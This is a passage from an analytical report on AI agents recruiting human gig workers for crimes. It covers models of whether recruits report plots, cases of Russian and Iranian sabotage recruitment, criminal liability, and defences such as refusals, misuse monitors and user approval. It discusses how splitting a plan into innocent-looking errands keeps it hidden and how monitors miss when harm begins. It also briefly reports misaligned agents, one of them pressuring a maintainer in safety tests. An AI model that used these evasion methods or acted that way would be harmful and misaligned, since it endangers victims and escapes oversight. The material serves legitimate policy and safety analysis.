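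People who turn the job down can also report it. If an agent has to approach ten people for every one it hires, and its messages reveal enough to worry them, then 200 people could report it instead of 20. If each person has a 1% chance of doing so (*p* = 1%), the chance that nobody does falls from 82% to 13%. This matters much more for an agent that openly recruits criminals than for one that offers ordinary errands, because someone who declines to rent a van has seen nothing worth reporting.

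### Where the model fails

Nobody has measured *p*, and it would differ greatly between taskers. Many would know nothing worth reporting. Suppose that 15 of the 20 do ordinary errands and never call anyone, while the other five have strange jobs and each have a 10% chance of raising the alarm. The chance that nobody raises the alarm is then 59%.

Reports may also be linked, because taskers on the same plot tend to receive the same cover story. Suppose half of all plots have a story so good that nobody suspects anything, and the other half have a poor one that gives each tasker a 10% chance of reporting. The average *p* is 5%, as in the middle column of the table, but about 56% of these plots would stay secret rather than 36%, because all the reports would come from the half with the poor story. Reports may also be linked when taskers know each other, since a nervous one may persuade the others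 to go to the police, or they may talk him out of it.

A report also has to reach someone who acts on it in time. If each tasker has a 5% chance of reporting but the police act soon enough on only one report in ten, each tasker has a 0.5% chance of prompting timely police action, and a plot with 20 taskers avoids it about 90% of the time. A report about a van is easy to set aside, for the reasons given above. Other reports will come too late to help the victims, because the tasker recognises the address only when news of the attack appears, though they may help to catch whoever was behind it.

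The model counts only taskers, but a bank, a marketplace, a security guard or the company that runs the AI could also notice something, which would make the plan harder to hide.

### Secrecy against control

Terrorist leaders face a version of the same problem. In *The terrorist's dilemma*, Shapiro asks whether the methods that groups use to monitor and discipline their members create weaknesses that governments can exploit. He uses case histories, the groups' own documents and agency theory, which studies what happens when one person works for another and their aims differ. Modern War Institute's *Irregular Warfare Podcast* describes the dilemma as a trade-off of security against command and control. A leader who wants an operation to go as planned has to give orders, check the work and track the money, and all of this can expose the group.

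Leaders accept that risk because they need close control over their members, according to an article by Shapiro summarised in Boing Boing (2013). People willing to join such groups tend to be undisciplined and passionate, and without close control they carry out overlapping attacks that defeat the group's own purposes. Successful leaders, from the IRA to al-Qaeda, have therefore watched their members closely and kept detailed records of pay, plans and spending, even though the whole organisation may collapse if the authorities capture a leader.

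Shapiro thinks this should reassure the public, according to Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015), because a group normally can't stay secret and still operate effectively. He calls al-Qaeda, which carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, "the exception that proves the rule". It had a degree of security in Afghanistan then that terrorist groups no longer have, so he argues that they can't carry out attacks on that scale.

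Unlike Shapiro's recruits, taskers aren't members of a movement. They may be calmer, but they also have no reason to care whether the project succeeds. An agent that splits tasks gives up a lot of control, because people who don't know the purpose of a job can't tell which details matter. The tasker in Glasgow mentioned the colour of the car door because she could see that somebody was thinking of buying the car. If the agent had disguised the job, she might have sent the photographs without mentioning the door.

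Keeping taskers ignorant of a plan can also make it harder to keep secret. A tasker who doesn't know there is a secret has no reason to keep it, and he may tell his flatmate about the odd job he did or post a picture of it.

The alarm formula also applies to reliability. If a plan needs 20 jobs and each has a 95% chance of success, all 20 will succeed only 36% of the time, and experience on RentAHuman suggests that the real chance for each job is lower than 95%. An agent can hire replacements or give the same job to two people, but each additional person is another potential witness.

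Unlike Shapiro's leaders, an agent can watch every tasker at once without deputies, and it won't get tired or quarrel with them. But it works largely in text, so the plan, the orders and the reports probably all exist in writing, often on a company's servers. Shapiro's leaders put their organisations at risk by keeping records like these.

### What hired saboteurs know

On the night of 20 March 2024, three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse in east London that held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) reports that they sent a video of the fire to Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old who had been in contact over Telegram with Wagner, a Russian paramilitary organisation. British investigators found that the three did not know they were working for Russia, though Earl did. ICCT classes his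 group as "believers", people who act out of support for the Kremlin, and says that he approached the Russians himself, whereas Sahuquillo writes that Wagner contacted him.

The network had hidden the client's identity from the three arsonists, but they knew they were burning down a warehouse. This seems to be usual in Russian sabotage. A German security source told OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, that low-level agents often don't know whether they work for organised crime or a secret service, because long chains of middlemen separate them from the client. According to The Insider's *Telegram recruiters seek saboteurs in EU countries*, reporters from the outlet Vot Tak answered Telegram advertisements for an "easy side job". Once the conversation became private, the recruiters openly discussed crimes and quoted prices for arson.

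Some handlers lie about the purpose instead. SSU (2026), Ukraine's security service, says that Russian operatives pose as its officers, threaten people with invented criminal cases and offer to drop the cases in return for tasks that include arson. ICCT describes handlers who, after an attempt to burn a house failed, offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived there. Someone could take that job for racist reasons without knowing that the client was targeting the house for Russia.

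Iranian recruitment in Israel looks more like task splitting. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper Haaretz into at least 70 Israelis arrested over a few months. Most had believed they were answering real job offers, and Haaretz called them "clueless". One young man had to buy a packet of cigarettes and photograph it, and another had to film a hotel lobby. None of those arrested had access to classified information.

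However, people accused of spying have a reason to say they knew nothing, and a court rejected that defence from a man named Stern. He had put up inflammatory notices, delivered packages and moved money in Jerusalem and Tel Aviv for somebody who called herself Anna. According to Hidabroot, an Israeli news site, the court found that he suspected early on that she worked for a foreign intelligence service and chose to ignore his suspicion. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports further convictions of Israelis who stayed in contact with foreign agents despite growing warning signs.

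These cases show that recruits can become suspicious without telling anyone, which is a problem for anyone who relies on them as witnesses. The order in which handlers assign jobs may partly explain this silence. ICCT found that recruits often began with simple tasks for very small sums, and that the tasks and the pay then grew together, in some cases ending in major arson or explosives attacks. By the time such a recruit understands what is going on, he has already taken money and perhaps broken the law, so reporting the handler means reporting himself. Escalation lets a recruit learn more about the plan than he would if the handler split it into small tasks among many people, but it gives the handler someone who has already shown that he turns up and keeps quiet.

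### Cheap recruits

ICCT and the think tank GLOBSEC have identified 172 people involved in Russian operations in Europe. About 95% had no formal link to Russian intelligence. Payment was the most important motive overall. Only 26 people had a clear pro-Kremlin stance, and most of them also took money. Forty-four of the 172 had criminal records, and 11 were under 18.

Around half travelled to the target country for the operation and left immediately afterwards. Most of them were paid a few hundred euros. The believers typically earned more, often several thousand, perhaps because they took on more ambitious attacks. Officials in Ukraine call recruits the "$300 people" after a standard price, according to LBC.

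The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, found a wider range of offers. According to the summary of its report in Dnes.bg's *Руските „еднократни“ саботьори сеят хаос в цяла Европа*, recruits are offered anything from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for more serious crimes, and in several cases the saboteurs never got paid. Vot Tak's reporters received offers of $1,500 to $3,000. Ukrainian military intelligence gives the same range in UNN's *Russia recruits agents in the EU via Telegram, WhatsApp, and Discord* (2026), but it also repeats other details from Vot Tak's investigation, so this is probably not independent confirmation.

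These networks find the few people who will risk prison for such sums. They are often poor, young, in debt or new to the country. RUSI's summary mentions a Ukrainian refugee who was 17 when he took part in an attack on an IKEA shop in Lithuania. The people who hired him reportedly offered him a BMW and about £8,000. The Lithuanian prosecutor thought that, if Russian agents had recruited him, he probably didn't understand the final aim. A court still sentenced him to three years in prison.

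### How often the plots fail

ICCT and GLOBSEC count 151 incidents linked to Russia in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026. The Associated Press' *Russia is trying to overwhelm Europe with its sabotage campaign* counted 145 by December 2025. The two lists cover much the same campaign, so their totals can't be added together. In an earlier set of 110 incidents, saboteurs carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21, or 19%, according to *Russia's Crime Terror Nexus*, a news report on the first ICCT and GLOBSEC study.

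That share could be too high or too low. Some successful sabotage goes uncounted because it looks like an accident or because nobody can connect it with Russia. Germany alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and the police rarely identified the perpetrators. Other cases are counted late. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in its update, 29 dated from before the summer of 2025 and had been missed. United24 Media's *Russia's Hybrid War on Europe Runs on Criminals* notes that there may also be many more foiled plots than the list shows, because intelligence services keep some of them secret.

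The figure also doesn't show how often recruits raise the alarm, because none of these datasets separates the reasons plots fail. A plot can fail because an informer talks, because the police are already watching the handler, or because two guards happen to walk past.

Investigators in Ukraine seem to do better after an attack than before it. The SSU's *‘The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor’* (2026) says that the service had recorded over 300 acts of sabotage and terrorism by Russia so far that year. Together with the police, it had solved 249 and prevented 84. These are the claims of a security service at war, and it doesn't explain how the categories overlap. Similarly, though, Ed Bogan, a former CIA officer, told LBC that disposable agents make it harder to stop an attack in advance and probably make it easier to identify the culprits afterwards.

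Israel's security agency, the Shin Bet, said it thwarted 120 Iranian spying incidents in 2025 and that prosecutors indicted 25 people, according to The Jerusalem Post. It said the number of plots had risen by 400% in a year. The agency can't count the plots it missed, so these figures don't show how often plots succeed.

Most of the known acts of Russian sabotage in Europe did minimal harm but used up security resources, according to *Russia wants to drain Europe's resources with its sabotage actions*, Ukrinform's summary of the Associated Press investigation. Redstall (2025) reports in *Acts of sabotage linked to Russia surge in Europe* that European intelligence services now spend as much time on Russian interference as on terrorism. After the attack on a Polish railway line in November 2025, which hurt nobody, Poland sent 10,000 troops to guard critical infrastructure.

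Disruption on this scale doesn't require much control. Bogan says the Russians don't need every agent to be reliable and may want only one act of vandalism from a recruit. The weaknesses Shapiro describes matter more in an operation with several roles. The GRU seems to have had these problems in Lithuania in September 2024, when it tried to burn equipment at a company that supplied Ukraine's army. It used one pair of arsonists, then a second pair who travelled from Spain and failed to start a fire, along with a Colombian go-between and a Cuban assigned to assess the damage. ICCT could identify all these roles because investigators had uncovered the network.

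The arsonists in this case worked in pairs, which is also typical. About 90% of the people in ICCT's data acted with at least one other person. In the alarm model, taskers are isolated and decide independently, but real recruits often have a friend or an accomplice with them.

### What an AI recruiter would change

An AI agent would make some of this work easier. Iranian handlers write to Israelis in Hebrew, and Russian handlers need recruits in a dozen countries. A language model can write fluently to all of them in their own languages and reply at any hour. It can also keep up a different false identity for each person without mixing up the identities.

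Recruiters can already reach many people with little effort. Vot Tak counted more than 20 million Telegram posts with concealed offers of sabotage in the first five months of 2026. A reporter quoted in ynet's *Small jobs, quick cash* says that Iranian recruiters approach people in bulk rather than picking individual targets. Most of the work comes after somebody replies, when a human recruiter has to talk to them, judge them and keep them interested. An AI agent would save recruiters the most time at that stage.

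An AI agent might also replace some of the go-betweens. The head of Latvia's State Security Service has said that GRU officers stay in Russia and find go-betweens in criminal groups, who pass tasks to local recruits, according to UNN's *Russia has launched a new campaign of sabotage against defense plants*. A go-between can identify people both above and below him, so his arrest is valuable to investigators. Replacing him with an agent would leave them with one fewer witness. But an agent would have trouble knowing whom to ask or frightening somebody who takes the money and disappears, both of which a local criminal can do.

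The recruits would be as unreliable as they are now. The agent would still have to pay them, and payments can leave a trail even in cryptocurrency. That trail may be more useful after an attack than before it. Kinga Redlowska, who co-wrote the RUSI report, points out that money moves quickly through cryptocurrency and informal cash services, while legal cooperation between countries is slow.

An agent that contacts more people will also attract more attention. Vot Tak's reporters got their information by posing as job seekers, and a police officer could do the same. A recruiter who talks to thousands of strangers can't easily tell which are journalists.

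Exposure of this kind does little harm to the Russian handlers, because they are out of the police's reach and can start again with new accounts. But the police may be able to arrest a private user who lives in the same country as his victims if a tasker or an undercover officer leads them to the account that paid. The survival of the state networks is therefore weak evidence that a lone criminal with an AI agent could run one for long.

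### Do these networks already use AI?

Handlers use AI a little, mainly to make content. LBC reports that a Russian handler sent a 69-year-old man from Kharkiv AI-generated images that showed a Ukrainian commander as a collaborator with Russia. The handler then arranged for him to get a pistol, and he tried to shoot the commander, but the weapon didn't fire. The images helped deceive him about the reason for the killing, but he knew he was meant to kill the commander. A person apparently chose the victim and ran the operation.

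The closest case to automated recruitment is in *VIPs This Way Please* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington. FDD found two Telegram channels that used AI-generated videos to appeal to Israelis, including government staff with access to secrets. It attributes the channels to Iran's intelligence ministry. The channels sent interested people to a bot that collected their details and vetted them before a human handler made contact. This let the handlers deal with more people while staying anonymous. FDD doesn't say that the bot used a language model, and a fixed list of questions could do the same job. The platforms removed the channels, and FDD doesn't report that anyone recruited this way carried out an attack.

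Both sides in the war in Ukraine recruit online. Meduza's *FSB says Ukrainian intelligence is recruiting Russians for sabotage* (2026) reports a claim by Russia's security service, the FSB, that Ukraine recruits through a popular dating bot on Telegram. The bot seems to be just a place to meet people, and the claim comes from one side in the war.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts whose behaviour matched schemes in which North Korean workers get remote IT jobs under false identities. The operators used ChatGPT to write text recruiting people in the United States to receive company laptops, which someone abroad would then control. Receiving a laptop is a simple physical job, and the person doing it may not know what it is part of. OpenAI couldn't establish who the operators were or whether they succeeded. It also noted that using AI at every step had exposed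 them, because the company could see their whole workflow and pass what it learned to the authorities.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows the savings more clearly, in a romance scam that probably operated from Cambodia. Advertisements led Indonesian men to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent them to Telegram, where human scammers and automated replies took over. ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and their Indonesian-speaking staff. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, a figure OpenAI could not verify. They still employed people to pressure the victims, and OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements were a key reason anyone responded.

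## Who would be legally responsible?

If an AI agent hired the taskers who carried out an attack, a court would have to decide which of the user, the agent's developer, the taskers and the agent itself were guilty. Krook has examined this question more closely than anyone else, mainly under English criminal law. He finds a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which the law can hold no person or company responsible. The gap exists, but he overstates it, partly because of how he counts it and partly because some of the law he relies on has changed.

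### The poisoned apple

Most serious crimes require both conduct and a guilty state of mind, usually an intention. In the old case of *Saunders and Archer*, as Krook tells it, one person had the intention and another carried out the conduct. Saunders poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife, who ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. Her conduct killed the child, but she did not know about the poison, so she was not guilty of murder. Saunders was guilty, although he never handed the child anything. In Krook's view, the wife was an innocent agent, and the law treats a person who uses an innocent agent as if they had done the act themselves.

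An accessory, by contrast, helps or encourages someone else to commit a crime. If a friend had supplied the poison knowing that Saunders meant to kill his wife, and she had died, the friend would have been an accessory to her murder. A court can punish an accessory as though he had committed the crime himself, and the help or encouragement can be slight. Krook cites a Court of Appeal case in which the judges considered a man who tells a husband that he intends to kill the husband's wife. If the husband replied "oh goody", that would be enough encouragement.

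A person hired to deliver a closed bag is an innocent agent if he doesn't know that it is for an attack. He is closer to an accomplice if he knows the "essential matters" of the crime, which don't include who the client is. Not knowing about Russia's involvement didn't make the London warehouse arsonists innocent agents.

A helper can also be guilty without knowing exactly which crime will take place. According to the summary of the UK Supreme Court's *R v Jogee* (2016), it is enough that the helper intentionally assists with a range of crimes and one of them takes place. Someone who rents a van for a man he knows is planning either a robbery or a kidnapping could be guilty of whichever happens. Krook adds that a policy of not asking questions may also count as a guilty mind, much as it did for Stern in Israel.

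Krook also relies on the 1975 case *R v Cogan and Leak*. Leak got his friend Cogan to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent, and Cogan said he had believed that she did. According to Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*, a case summary for law students, Cogan was convicted of rape because his belief was unreasonable, and his conviction was later overturned. Krook, however, writes that Cogan was never charged. The appeal judges, quoted in *Regina v Cogan and Another*, held that Cogan's lack of intent made no difference to Leak's guilt, because Leak was using him "as a means to procure a criminal purpose".

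Krook is right that someone who organises a crime can be guilty even if the person who carries it out is not. But he understates the risk to the innocent agent. A tasker who honestly thought a job was legal may still be put on trial, and the first court to hear the case may not accept that defence.

### Five scenarios and a tally

Krook applies these rules to five scenarios, each with the same four parties. He concludes that the AI agent is never legally responsible, because it is not a legal person and the law doesn't regard it as having a mind that could be guilty. These are his answers for the other three parties.

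| Scenario | User liable? | Developer liable? | Tasker liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| Criminal user | Yes | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Unknown user | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Many agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

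In Krook's example of a misaligned agent, a user asks only for money and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme. Krook holds neither the user nor the developer criminally responsible, because the user didn't intend a crime and the developer didn't foresee one. A user who does intend a crime, such as the bank robber in another of his examples, is easy to hold responsible. The developer of the robber's agent might be criminally negligent if it foresaw such a use and built in no safeguards at all. If it did build in safeguards, it could argue that the user broke the chain of causation by getting around them.

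A user might stay anonymous by hiding behind a shell company or running an open model that needs no account. Investigators may then be unable to tell whether the agent followed the user's instructions or deviated from them. The tasker may be the only person they can identify, and Krook thinks this would give them a strong incentive to find a way to blame the tasker.

When several users instruct one agent, each is responsible for the part of the crime that they knew about or intended. Users who agree to commit a crime are guilty of conspiracy even if the crime never happens. Krook cites as precedent a case in which a group agreed to shoot a friend in the leg if he was convicted of burglary, to get him a lighter sentence. In the last scenario, agents recruit further agents, perhaps running on models from several companies. The user who started the chain may be too remote from the crime to have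 intended or foreseen it, and each developer can argue that it was too remote as well.

This gives 20 outcomes, each for one party in one scenario. Krook counts one in which the party is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* repeats the count, reporting that nine combinations "produce no liability at all". This does not mean that nobody would be liable for nearly half of these crimes, because a bank robber, for example, is still guilty when the software he used is not.

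The tables don't quite match these totals either. They contain one yes, eight noes, eight conditional answers, and three developers who are unlikely or very unlikely to be liable. Krook seems to have counted the "very unlikely" developer as the ninth no and the other two as conditional.

Five of the nine noes are for the AI agent, which would get a no even if every human involved went to prison. A sixth is for the unknown user. In the table, he asked for a crime, so the difficulty is finding him. The rest are for the user and the developer of the misaligned agent and, probably, the developer in the scenario with many agents. No scenario rules out everybody, because the tasker might have known in any of them.

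### Where the law has moved

Krook says that a user who asks for one crime and gets a worse one is responsible for the worse crime if he foresaw it as possible, a rule from the 1985 case *Chan Wing-siu*. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Jogee*. Jogee had been outside a house with a bottle, shouting at his friend Hirsi to do something to Paul Fyfe, and Hirsi stabbed Fyfe to death. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he took part in the attack and realised that Hirsi might use the knife intending serious harm. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong because the prosecution must prove an intention to assist or encourage the crime. Foresight is only evidence of that intention, though sometimes strong evidence.

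Suppose a user has an agent hire a tasker to frighten his business partner, and the tasker deliberately kills the partner. Before the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Jogee*, the user would have been guilty of murder if he had realised that this might happen. Now a jury would have to find that he meant to help or encourage such an attack, at least if the need arose. If the jury doesn't find this, he is very likely still guilty of manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The court kept the rule that a person who joins in a crime is guilty of at least manslaughter if somebody dies and any reasonable person would have seen that the crime risked harm.

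The other change works against taskers. Krook writes that if the user calls off the bank robbery, taskers who helped are immune from prosecution unless they also encouraged him, because accessories become liable only when the crime goes ahead. His source is a 2006 Law Commission report, but the Serious Crime Act 2007 then created separate offences of intentionally encouraging or assisting a crime, which apply even if nobody commits it. A tasker who knowingly finds a getaway car for a robbery that never happens could be guilty under the Act.

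The Act may be less useful against a user whose agent never contacts a person, because the user has encouraged only software, which can't commit a crime. Conspiracy requires at least two people to agree, so a lone user could be guilty of it only if a tasker knowingly joined in.

### What is left of the gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines whose behaviour their manufacturers can't foresee. Krook summarises him as arguing that society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do. There is no such gap when the user is malicious. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) points out that an owner who intends an algorithm to commit a crime is as guilty as someone who commits it with any other tool.

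Legal scholars call the difficult cases that remain "hard AI crime", which Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) define by four conditions in *‘Hard AI Crime’*. The AI chooses how to reach its goal, no human takes part in those choices, and none of the people behind the AI intended the crime or could reasonably have foreseen it. If the crime requires a particular purpose, the AI must also have acted for that purpose.

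Their example is a trading agent told to maximise profit. It works out that it can do so by placing large orders it means to cancel, which misleads other traders and is illegal. Navinder Sarao used the same method before the "flash crash" of 2010, in which US markets lost about a trillion dollars in 20 minutes. His software placed the orders, but it followed a strategy he had chosen, and the authorities traced it to him. The trading agent's offence would be a hard AI crime because no person chose the strategy, whereas Sarao's was an ordinary crime committed with a computer.

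When an agent works through taskers, there is a gap in responsibility only if the taskers didn't know about the plan either, and the user, the developer and every tasker are free of blame. This could happen, particularly if a misaligned agent splits its plan into errands. The Mythos 5 agent in the AI Security Institute's tests came fairly close to this, since nobody had told it to pressure a maintainer into accepting malicious code. If the code had done damage, a prosecutor would have struggled to find anyone who intended the harm, but a victim could at least have argued that somebody had set up the tests carelessly.

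Carelessness is more often enough to make someone liable in civil law, where a victim sues for compensation. To win a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The victim doesn't have to show that anyone intended harm. A family might therefore win damages for a death even if no one could be convicted of a crime.

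Nerantzi and Sartor argue that a harm for which nobody is culpable may be a tragedy or a civil wrong but isn't a crime, and that criminal law hasn't failed by leaving it unpunished. They worry instead about deterrence, because someone may gain more from a crime than any civil penalty would take away.

The gap in liability should also shrink as people learn what agents do. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy that users or, more probably, programmers could be liable if they knew that a crime was a natural and probable consequence of using their program. In 2018, few programmers could have known that their program would probably lead to a crime by hiring strangers. Each published incident makes it harder for programmers and users to claim ignorance, but someone who knows that agents sometimes deceive people still knows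 far less than someone who knows that an agent will probably organise an assault.

### Reforms aimed at people

Krook proposes strict liability for users where a risk is common knowledge, so nobody would have to prove intention or carelessness. His model is the Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal is liable if it gets loose and hurts someone. An agent might count as dangerous if it lacked safeguards or had a record of criminal behaviour, which would give users a reason to choose a safer one. Krook concedes that the rule wouldn't cover a user whose agent had never misbehaved before. The Animals Act deals with compensation, and extending the idea to criminal convictions is a much bigger step. Nerantzi and Sartor think strict criminal liability is hard to reconcile with the principle that only a culpable person deserves to be convicted.

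The case for strict liability is weaker for taskers. Krook recommends it in his introduction and conclusion but doesn't argue for it in his chapter on taskers. Taken literally, his recommendation could allow somebody who rented a van in good faith to be convicted. Strict liability would also discourage taskers from coming forward as witnesses. A tasker who realises afterwards what he was part of is one of the few people who can expose the plan, but he would be confessing to a crime by calling the police.

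That chapter does discuss a duty of care, which would require taskers to take reasonable care that an agent isn't giving them illegal orders. In his example, a tasker who accepts a huge transfer of money without checking would be negligent. That seems fair for money, since most people know that strangers don't send large sums for no reason. Reasonable care is harder to define for an errand, because even an odd detail will usually turn out to be innocent. Taskers also can't be especially careful with AI clients if they have no good way to tell which clients are AIs, as is the case on RentAHuman.

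A new offence of bypassing an AI's safeguards would let the police act before anybody got hurt. Krook recognises that it could burden people who jailbreak models for research, so he would require that the user did it knowingly. But the US Government Accountability Office's investigators knowingly bypassed the safeguards of four chatbots, so the offence would also need to require a harmful purpose. It would still miss a user who asks the AI only for a courier, because he doesn't have to bypass any safeguard.

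A developer's liability depends largely on how a court measures negligence. Some scholars use a formula under which a developer is negligent if *P* × *L* > *B*. In the standard version, *P* is the probability of the harm, *L* is its size, and *B* is the cost of the precaution that would have prevented it. Suppose a £1 million check on hiring would have removed a 1% chance of a £500 million disaster. The expected harm is £5 million, so leaving out the check is negligent however useful the agent is. Krook instead treats *B* as the usefulness of the product, and fears that developers will weigh a cure for cancer against whatever damage their agents do. Under the standard version, the benefits of AI matter only if the precaution would sacrifice them.

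Developers would also have the defence that they followed accepted practice. Under English law, a professional isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of his profession accepts, provided the practice stands up to logical scrutiny. Developers can't easily use this defence while the industry has no settled practice for agents that hire people. If the industry later adopts a weak standard, though, the defence could protect the developers of many products with poor safeguards.

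Krook would go further and make developers strictly liable for large-scale harm to society, as the law does with chemicals that get into rivers. This would push companies to take precautions. But after more than 20 years of research, people can still jailbreak these systems, so a company could face a criminal conviction even after taking every known precaution. Strict civil liability seems easier to defend, since somebody has to bear the loss and the developer is usually better able to than the victim.

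Krook's most promising idea is an Australian approach called systems intentionality, which lets a court infer a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices. This would help because a large company can cause harm that no one in it intended or foresaw, since thousands of employees each work on a small part of the product. Under this approach, a developer that let its agent hire strangers without testing what it would hire them to do might be reckless, even if no director had considered the question. The evidence would be in the company's files. Other countries may not accept the approach, though. Nerantzi and Sartor note that English-speaking and German legal scholars have long disagreed about whether a company can be culpable at all.

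### Reforms aimed at the agent

Krook rejects punishing the AI itself because there is nothing suitable to punish. If the authorities shut down one running copy of a model, the user can start again in a new chat window, and banning the whole model would also punish everyone who was using it for something harmless. Abbott and Sarch's *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* finds that a coherent theoretical case can be made for punishing AI, and that doing so might deter some crimes. But it concludes that the drawbacks and the radical legal changes aren't justified, and favors modest changes to the laws that apply to people.

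*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) reports a survey in which participants wanted to punish AI systems for offences but doubted that punishment would deter the systems or satisfy the wish for retribution. They were also unwilling to let AI systems own assets, which the systems would need to pay a fine.

Nerantzi and Sartor would set up a separate system that aims only to deter, without assigning blame. They draw on an economic theory in which a criminal compares a crime's gain with its expected penalty. In its simplest form, a penalty *s* with a probability *p* of being imposed deters a crime worth *g* if *p* × *s* > *g*. A crime that earns £1,000 and has a 25% chance of being punished therefore needs a penalty of more than £4,000. Applying this theory to people is open to the objections that they often don't reason this way and that they have a moral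 right not to be treated as mere instruments for deterring others. Neither objection applies to an AI that chooses its actions by calculating their expected value.

That limits the proposal to a particular kind of AI. A trading program may have an explicit measure of value from which a designer can subtract a penalty. An agent built on a language model generally has only its training and text instructions, and it's unclear whether the threat of a fine would change what it does. A project at the Max Planck Institute also proposes building deterrence into the agent, but it would punish only the people who leave out such a mechanism or delegate carelessly, not the agent itself.

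*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for agents that refuse to break the law. An agent would be loyal to its user only within legal limits, and the law would place duties directly on the agent. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies the proposal's central innovation as giving agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. Older proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, but current models can read a statute and reason about it with some reliability. O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly concerned with future agents that can do any computer work as well as human experts, especially agents employed by governments, because officials are often immune from lawsuits. They present their proposal as a complement to holding developers and users liable.

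A legal duty on AI agents to refuse illegal tasks would work fairly well when an agent divides a plan among taskers, because the agent usually has the whole plan, while the taskers may not know what the plan is. The duty would be less effective when a user divides the plan himself and gives each agent one errand, because an agent asked only to hire a van has no more information than the tasker does. A criminal can also look for an agent that wasn't designed to follow the law.

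All these proposals assume that a court can tell which AI did what. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man in 2030 who lets an agent improve his slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and brings in several other companies' AIs. Three months later, the FBI comes to his door because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and none of the companies recognises the AI that approved the connection.

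Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which links each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which picks out an AI actor with stable goals that a penalty could influence. To achieve both, they propose a company owned by humans and run by AIs, which they call an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued, and an action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate unique to that company. The owners would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The AIs would have their own reason to obey the law, because damages would use up the money and computing power they need for their goals. This partly answers Krook's objection to punishing AI, because copies that share an account all lose the money when a court empties it.

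If an A-corp hired a tasker who then hurt someone, the victim would at least know whom to sue. Arbel and colleagues expect too few people to adopt A-corps voluntarily, so they want the law to require them. Someone planning a crime would have a strong reason to ignore that requirement or to name a stranger as the owner. An A-corp also can't lose more money than it holds, so one with £500 risks only that amount, however much harm its taskers do.

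## How could the recruitment of taskers be prevented?

The threat of prison or a large fine may deter some users and make developers more careful, but courts mostly act after the harm has happened. An earlier defence would stop the agent from hiring the tasker, or make the tasker more likely to refuse. Recruitment takes several steps, and somebody could check the job at each one. A model has to write the job, the agent has to post it, a marketplace has to publish it, a client has to fund it, and a tasker has to decide to do it.

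Most of the checks are still proposals. The main exception is a set of simple screening rules that two researchers designed to catch fraud and tested on real bounties from RentAHuman.

### Refusals and monitors

When refusals work, they barely affect honest users, because most of them never see one. But users can get round refusals, as the US Government Accountability Office's investigators did, and a model has no obvious reason to refuse a user who asks only for a courier.

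Developers can add a monitor, a second system that reads what passes between the user and the agent and can interrupt it. The monitor can consider many requests together, even if each looks harmless alone. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) found that, in simulated conversations, the best monitors were good at recognising harm that a user had spread over many requests, but all of them were poor at telling when it began. Timing matters a lot when an agent hires people, because a tasker may have already done the job if a warning comes an hour late, though the warning may still help the police.

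A monitor also needs access to the relevant requests. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that filters on marketplaces for agents must evaluate combinations of steps that look harmless individually. The agent's developer is well placed to do this if one user gives the whole project to one agent. But the developer can't do it for a model that runs on a user's own computer, and a marketplace can check only the jobs posted on it.

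Honest users lose some privacy under monitoring, and those with unusual projects will be interrupted more often, because a crime novelist or a company testing its own security may ask for much the same things as an attacker.

### Asking the user before hiring

An agent could show its user each job before posting it. OpenAI's Operator already hands control to the user at checkout, and an agent could pause in the same way before hiring someone. Mehta and Deshkumar want MCP software to block high-risk marketplace jobs until a person explicitly approves them. They also suggest that marketplaces require approval for bounties that exceed a set price or number of workers, or fall into a risky category.

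*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a general version called an oversight layer. A monitor detects when an agent needs outside intervention, and an interface lets a reviewer reject the action or give the agent more information. The reviewer might be the user, a manager who oversees the agents her staff use, or another automated system if there are too many flags for people to handle.

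User approval is better suited to stopping misaligned and hijacked agents, whose users would object if they knew what the agents were doing, than malicious users, who will say yes. In Krook's example, the user who typed "make me lots of money" would have a chance to stop the pyramid scheme before the agent hired anyone. But the request for approval has to reach the right person, which did not happen when the agent Ash asked before resetting its email account. The user should also see the exact message that the tasker will receive, because a misaligned agent might leave the important part out of a summary.

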